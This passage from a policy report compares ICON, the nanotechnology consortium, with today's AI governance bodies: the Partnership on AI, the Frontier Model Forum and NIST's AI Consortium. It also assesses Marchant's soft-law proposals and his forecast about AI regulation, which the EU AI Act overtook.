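With so many programmes, an AI developer could hardly know which to follow. Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach had proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee that would collect existing proposals, look for gaps and contradictions between them, warn of new problems, score programmes against their stated goals, and bring interested parties together to negotiate solutions. It would also serve as a trusted source for journalists and the public, but it would not write rules of its own.

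The closest connection between ICON and Marchant's proposals for AI is a footnote in *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024). The footnote lists ICON as a "now defunct" example of a multistakeholder organisation that performed such a coordinating function. It cites a 2015 article by Marchant and Wallach on coordinating the governance of technology, which Marchant's 2019 paper also cites for the committee.

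The committee would resemble ICON, which gathered research in a database, held workshops where rival groups identified gaps, and aimed to be a credible source for outsiders. But ICON mostly coordinated knowledge about hazards, while the committee would coordinate governance schemes and publicly grade them. Grading is much more likely to annoy sponsors. Even ICON's milder attempt to have readers rate scientific papers drew few participants.

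In 2019 Marchant listed the questions the proposal left open, including who would pay for the committee, who would staff it and how it could remain an "honest broker". ICON had failed to find lasting funding, and its reliance on company money had weakened its claim to be an honest broker. The 2019 paper would have been stronger if it had discussed this experience.

### The lessons drawn in 2020 and 2024

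The next step was a special issue of *Jurimetrics*, a law journal, in 2020. ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* describes it as the first stage of an Arizona State project on AI, followed by a survey of current AI programmes and then work on making them more effective. The Charles Koch Foundation paid for the project, whose stated purpose was to study soft law as an alternative to traditional rules that can slow innovation and go out of date. The project began with a fairly clear view of what was wrong with hard law, though its funding does not discredit the results.

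Four case studies covered nanotechnology, the life sciences, environmental technologies, and information and communication technologies. In the nanotechnology study, Diana Bowman found that the voluntary calls for data, including the EPA's, had failed to achieve their objectives. Tournas and Bowman summarise the same study more favourably. They see the schemes as valuable because they were designed while the science was still uncertain and the products were still reaching the market. That is a fair point about readiness, but introducing a scheme early does not solve the pacing problem if the scheme achieves little.

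*Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) brought the four cases together. According to a later account by Marchant and colleagues, one of its conclusions was that programmes can succeed if they give industry suitable incentives to comply, and tend to fail otherwise. Abbott and colleagues had pointed to the same lack of incentives eight years earlier. The closing article's abstract refers to nanotechnology as a field and does not mention ICON, and neither do Tournas and Bowman.

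By 2024 the view of nanotechnology governance had become harsher in some respects. Marchant and colleagues wrote that many of the early attempts "disappeared nearly as quickly as they appeared". Industry settled on a handful that had funding and well-known backers, such as the chemical company BASF's code of conduct and the framework by Environmental Defense and DuPont. International bodies lasted longer. ISO's nanotechnology committee kept going and had published 110 standards by 2024, probably because companies needed common definitions and test methods to do business. The paper mentions ICON only in the footnote about coordination, not in its discussion of nanotechnology.

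The same authors called nanotechnology "hugely successful" at involving diverse groups, and said that this had made its use socially and economically beneficial. The support for this is thin. They relied largely on an article by Andrew Maynard, who had sat on ICON's executive committee and so was not a neutral source. They also reported that the worst fears about nanomaterials had not come true, with no sign of a new wave of diseases like those caused by asbestos. If the materials were less dangerous than people feared, weak voluntary schemes would have done little damage, and their failure would be a poor guide to what would happen with a more dangerous technology.

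For AI, the 2024 paper advised agreeing early on one or two central programmes and building on them, because hundreds of competing programmes had caused widespread confusion. It also argued that voluntary measures would not win public trust without some form of reporting to show that companies had carried them out. It suggested public reports on risky activities, required by law or arranged by other means. Abbott and colleagues had found similar monitoring missing in nanotechnology.

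### The forecast and the EU AI Act

In January 2019 Marchant thought it "safe to say" that there would be no comprehensive traditional regulation of AI for some time, except perhaps after a disaster. The European Commission seemed to agree. In its 2018 strategy it proposed guidelines and no new binding rules, which disappointed many members of the European Parliament, though it promised to review existing law if necessary.

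The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a little over two years after the forecast, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and places binding duties on others, with obligations phased in over time. No disaster had prompted it. The forecast's phrase "for some time" is too vague to be plainly false, and five and a half years is a long time in AI. But the forecast gave readers little reason to expect such a law from Europe so soon, and Marchant's reasoning about governments' reluctance to regulate fitted the EU badly.

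The nanotechnology record could have been a warning. In November 2009, while ICON was still active, the EU adopted labelling and safety reporting requirements for nanomaterials in cosmetics, and in 2011 it added labelling for food. The United States mostly relied on its existing statutes. Marchant and colleagues drew the right lesson in 2024. They cited the AI Act as among the first comprehensive laws of its type and predicted that the EU would probably be first to legislate on quantum technology too, but they did not revisit the 2019 forecast.

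The EU AI Act supports the pacing problem more than it supports the forecast. ChatGPT appeared while the EU was negotiating the Act, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the Commission's draft lacked. The finished Act also relies on technical standards and a voluntary code of practice for its details, so hard and soft law now operate together, much as Abbott and colleagues had recommended for nanotechnology.

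The forecast has held up well in the United States. Marchant and colleagues noted in 2024 that Congress had imposed no binding requirements on the AI industry, though Colorado had passed its own law. In a later article for the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology, *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, Marchant wrote that the federal government was not regulating AI and was threatening states that did. Marchant proposed that states use private standards to protect companies from liability. In 2019 Marchant had suggested that courts might hold a company's failure to follow such a standard against it, so the emphasis has moved from penalty to reward. Protection from liability could supply the incentive that the nanotechnology schemes lacked, provided the standard is demanding and somebody checks that companies meet it.

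## How far do today's AI consortia resemble ICON?

AI companies now take part in several consortia, standing bodies through which they share information or agree on practices, among themselves or with others. Three of these resemble ICON in different ways. The Partnership on AI has a similar mix of members, the Frontier Model Forum depends on company money, and a consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does similar technical groundwork. Marchant and Abbott do not compare ICON with any of them in their work on it, so the comparison is original to this report. It relies heavily on how the three bodies describe themselves.

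### The Partnership on AI

A group of large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, formed the Partnership on AI in September 2016. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, and over half were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). Such groups never came close to a majority in ICON. The Partnership's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (July 2026) put its membership at more than 150 organisations in over 20 countries. It also acknowledged that meetings on AI governance, including the Partnership's own, tend to take place in expensive cities that civil society groups and people from poorer countries struggle to reach. Pat Mooney of the ETC Group had made much the same complaint about ICON.

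Companies and charitable foundations both fund the Partnership. Its staff write its policy papers and rarely disclose which members contributed, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has softened a paper. The Partnership has called for special visas for AI researchers and opposed using algorithms to assess defendants before trial. It also oversaw a contest to detect deepfakes, convincing AI-made forgeries of real people.

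Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019, hoping to influence companies. It wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards to match. It resigned in October 2020 with a letter that complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and it added that members' views differed too radically for their joint work to be of much use to it. The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the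 best-known sellers.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that it had been running programmes for only two years and that changing industry practice takes time. Lyons told VentureBeat that corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because they took part. The examples were Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the deepfake contest and some work on fairness and transparency with companies Lyons would not name. On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

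This is weak evidence of changed conduct. Entering a contest requires little of a large company, and Facebook had its own reasons to want deepfakes detected. The clearest change that year came in June, when Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police. They did so during mass protests, and there is no evidence linking the decision to the Partnership.

Access Now's experience isn't conclusive either, since a year is a short trial. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had all led or supported bans on facial recognition and were still members. They could campaign outside the Partnership, much as Consumers Union had made its own statement to the EPA while belonging to ICON. But a body that seeks consensus between Amazon and people who want to ban one of Amazon's products is unlikely to publish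 anything decisive about that product, however many seats civil society has.

In 2026 the Partnership announced a public tracker where organisations report what they are doing about responsible AI, and a separate annual assessment of whether those actions produce results. The tracker will probably make the industry look better than it is, as ICON's survey of workplaces did, because careful companies have more to report. The assessment is more promising, and if it names companies that fall short, it will go further than anything ICON attempted.

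### The Frontier Model Forum

The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 and promised to share best practices with each other, lawmakers and researchers. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's list of news. Membership is for developers of frontier models, which the Forum defines as general-purpose models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year.

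Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The founders had planned an advisory board "drawing from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*, but the later description of its governance does not include one. The Forum would go in the firms' corner of Abbott and Snidal's governance triangle. Critics who thought companies had too much influence over ICON would have the same objection to the Forum.

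Yet the Frontier Model Forum has asked more of its members than ICON did. An earlier version of its entry rules required applicants to show that they reviewed the safety of their models, that a review could delay or suspend a release, and that they supported outside evaluations. Applicants also had to promise at least three years of funding. ICON had no comparable requirements, and a similar funding promise might have helped it through the recession.

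The Forum's main achievement is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); attempts to break into or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared all three kinds of information, and that this had "supported firms' efforts to improve the safety and security" of their models.

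That is the closest any of the three consortia comes to evidence of changed conduct, but it is the Forum's own claim, and the Forum gives no example of a company that fixed a particular weakness. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

The Frontier Model Forum also publishes technical reports and funds research through its AI Safety Fund. Its members have developed a shared method for rating how serious it is when someone bypasses a model's cyber safeguards, which the Forum presented with endorsements from Amazon and Anthropic. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked theft of their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Theft hurts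 all three companies, so it is easy for them to cooperate against it. Their agreement is weak evidence of whether they would cooperate on a safety measure that made one of them lose a lead.

### The NIST consortium

NIST, the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, announced its consortium in November 2023. Work began in January 2024 under the name AI Safety Institute Consortium. More than 280 organisations joined. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* lists state and local governments, non-profit groups, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among them.

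According to NIST, it renamed its consortium the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026 and refocused it on measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. FedScoop wrote that the consortium had "reemerged", and in July NIST expected activity to resume in earnest in August. On 20 October the consortium was still recruiting under the same name, although NIST now described its subject as "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the federal government has adopted that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The consortium is separate from the former AI Safety Institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which evaluates companies' models under voluntary agreements.

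NIST runs the consortium, screens applicants and signs a research agreement with each member. Members contribute expertise and may also supply data, models or meeting space. NIST promises that the work will be "open and transparent", but the agreement restricts members' public statements about the consortium to one prescribed paragraph. Anyone planning an opinion piece must submit it for clearance, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. This rule would have been awkward for ICON because its critics were already suspicious of it.

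The consortium's six task groups are better placed than ICON's workshops were to produce the standard test methods that ICON's experts kept asking for. One NIST group is writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI systems that will go into the formal standards process. Other groups are preparing templates for documenting models and looking for gaps in the science of evaluation, and a group on chemical and biological security is restarting. None of this is evidence that a member has changed its conduct, and NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium.

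### Five questions for all four

| | ICON | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | NIST AI Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays?** | Mostly companies, with some federal grants | Companies and foundations | Member companies, through fees | Government, with help in kind from members |
| **Who can say no?** | No published voting rule | Its leadership; members who disagree can leave | A board of member companies | NIST |
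| **Information or commitments?** | Public information and advice | Public information and voluntary guidance | Confidential information, with conditions for joining | Measurement methods and draft standards |
| **Does anyone check?** | No | Independent assessment planned | Companies give evidence when they join | Not through the consortium |
| **What if the host or main funder withdraws?** | It stopped | Untested; it has a broad membership | Untested; a few companies would have to fill the gap | Uncertain; its aims already change with government priorities |

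None of these bodies can stop a company from releasing a model. The Forum's entry rules come closest, but the company still decides whether to delay a release.

ICON's sponsors and host seem to have let it lapse. NIST remained as host of its consortium, but the consortium went quiet and came back with "safety" gone from its name and adoption among its aims. A government host is less likely to run out of money than a university centre, but it answers to politicians, a risk that ICON's history doesn't cover. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

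### Where the comparison holds

ICON and the AI consortia started from a similar lack of knowledge. In 2004 nobody could predict a nanomaterial's toxicity from its properties, and in 2026 NIST still needs a task group to identify open questions about how to evaluate AI. In both fields companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Environmental Defense had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to learn about DuPont's production processes, and the Forum says it draws on the "technical and operational expertise of its member firms". A consortium would probably know too little without the companies, but depending on them will make it hard to persuade critics that it is independent.

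Company funding causes the same suspicion in AI, though it is less likely to run out. The Forum's members include some of the richest companies in the world, so they would stop paying only if they no longer wanted the Forum. The Forum is therefore more secure than ICON as long as its members find it useful, but they have more power over it if they don't.

### Where it breaks down

The nanomaterials industry was so large and scattered that the EPA could not identify all the companies in it, whereas the most capable AI models come from a handful of developers, few enough that their chief executives could meet in one room. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls in September 2026.

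A public handbook like the GoodNanoGuide would be of little use to those six, because ICON wrote for companies that lacked safety information, and the biggest AI developers produce much of it themselves. It would be more useful to the many smaller businesses that build products on other companies' models. NIST's documentation templates may be the closest existing equivalent. Monitoring, which ICON never tried, would be far easier with only six companies to watch.

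Competition makes ICON's openness harder to copy. ICON's database held references to published papers, so sponsors didn't have to reveal private information. The most useful facts about AI safety are often unpublished, and a company may fear that sharing them will help a rival or an attacker, or break antitrust law. A confidential exchange like the Forum's lets companies share facts that they would not put in a public database. But confidentiality excludes the civil society groups whose presence made ICON multistakeholder, so AI probably needs a separate public body to report on incidents and on whether companies keep their promises.

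Speed is a clearer problem for the ICON model. The GoodNanoGuide's years as a test version did little harm, because nanomaterials changed fairly slowly. The Forum received its mandate to set up information-sharing in July 2023, and its members signed the agreement 20 months later, which is long enough for several generations of AI models to come and go. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in November that by some estimates AI could train a more powerful successor without human help as soon as the following summer. Even if that estimate is several years too early, ten-year goals like those set at ICON's workshop would be out of date long before the ten years were up.

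AI's possible harms are also larger than nanotechnology's. The Forum concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, any of which could hurt people who have never used the product. An unsafe nanomaterials workshop mostly endangered its own workers. Voluntary nanotechnology schemes could miss most companies without disaster, partly because the materials turned out to be less dangerous than feared. With AI, one careless developer outside the consortium might cause a disaster. Shared warnings are therefore more valuable for AI, but a body that can only share warnings is much less adequate.

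The difference most favourable to AI consortia is that their sponsors face the prospect of binding law, which ICON's sponsors hardly did. The EU already has its AI Act. By December 2026 the US Congress had three serious bills before it or in draft that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One would require a licence before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described this requirement as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

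AI developers face a much stronger threat of government regulation than the one that led a dozen carbon nanotube companies to organise in 2010. This threat gives them a reason to work on standards that a regulator might later adopt, but also a reason to write weak standards first, in the hope that legislators will accept them.

OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body for AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies would call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and model it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for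 Frontier AI*.

The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and they decided to go ahead without it. The government might still endorse their effort. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported in October that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. FINRA, which is supervised by a federal agency, can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, but the AI companies have not said what their authority could do to a member that broke its rules.
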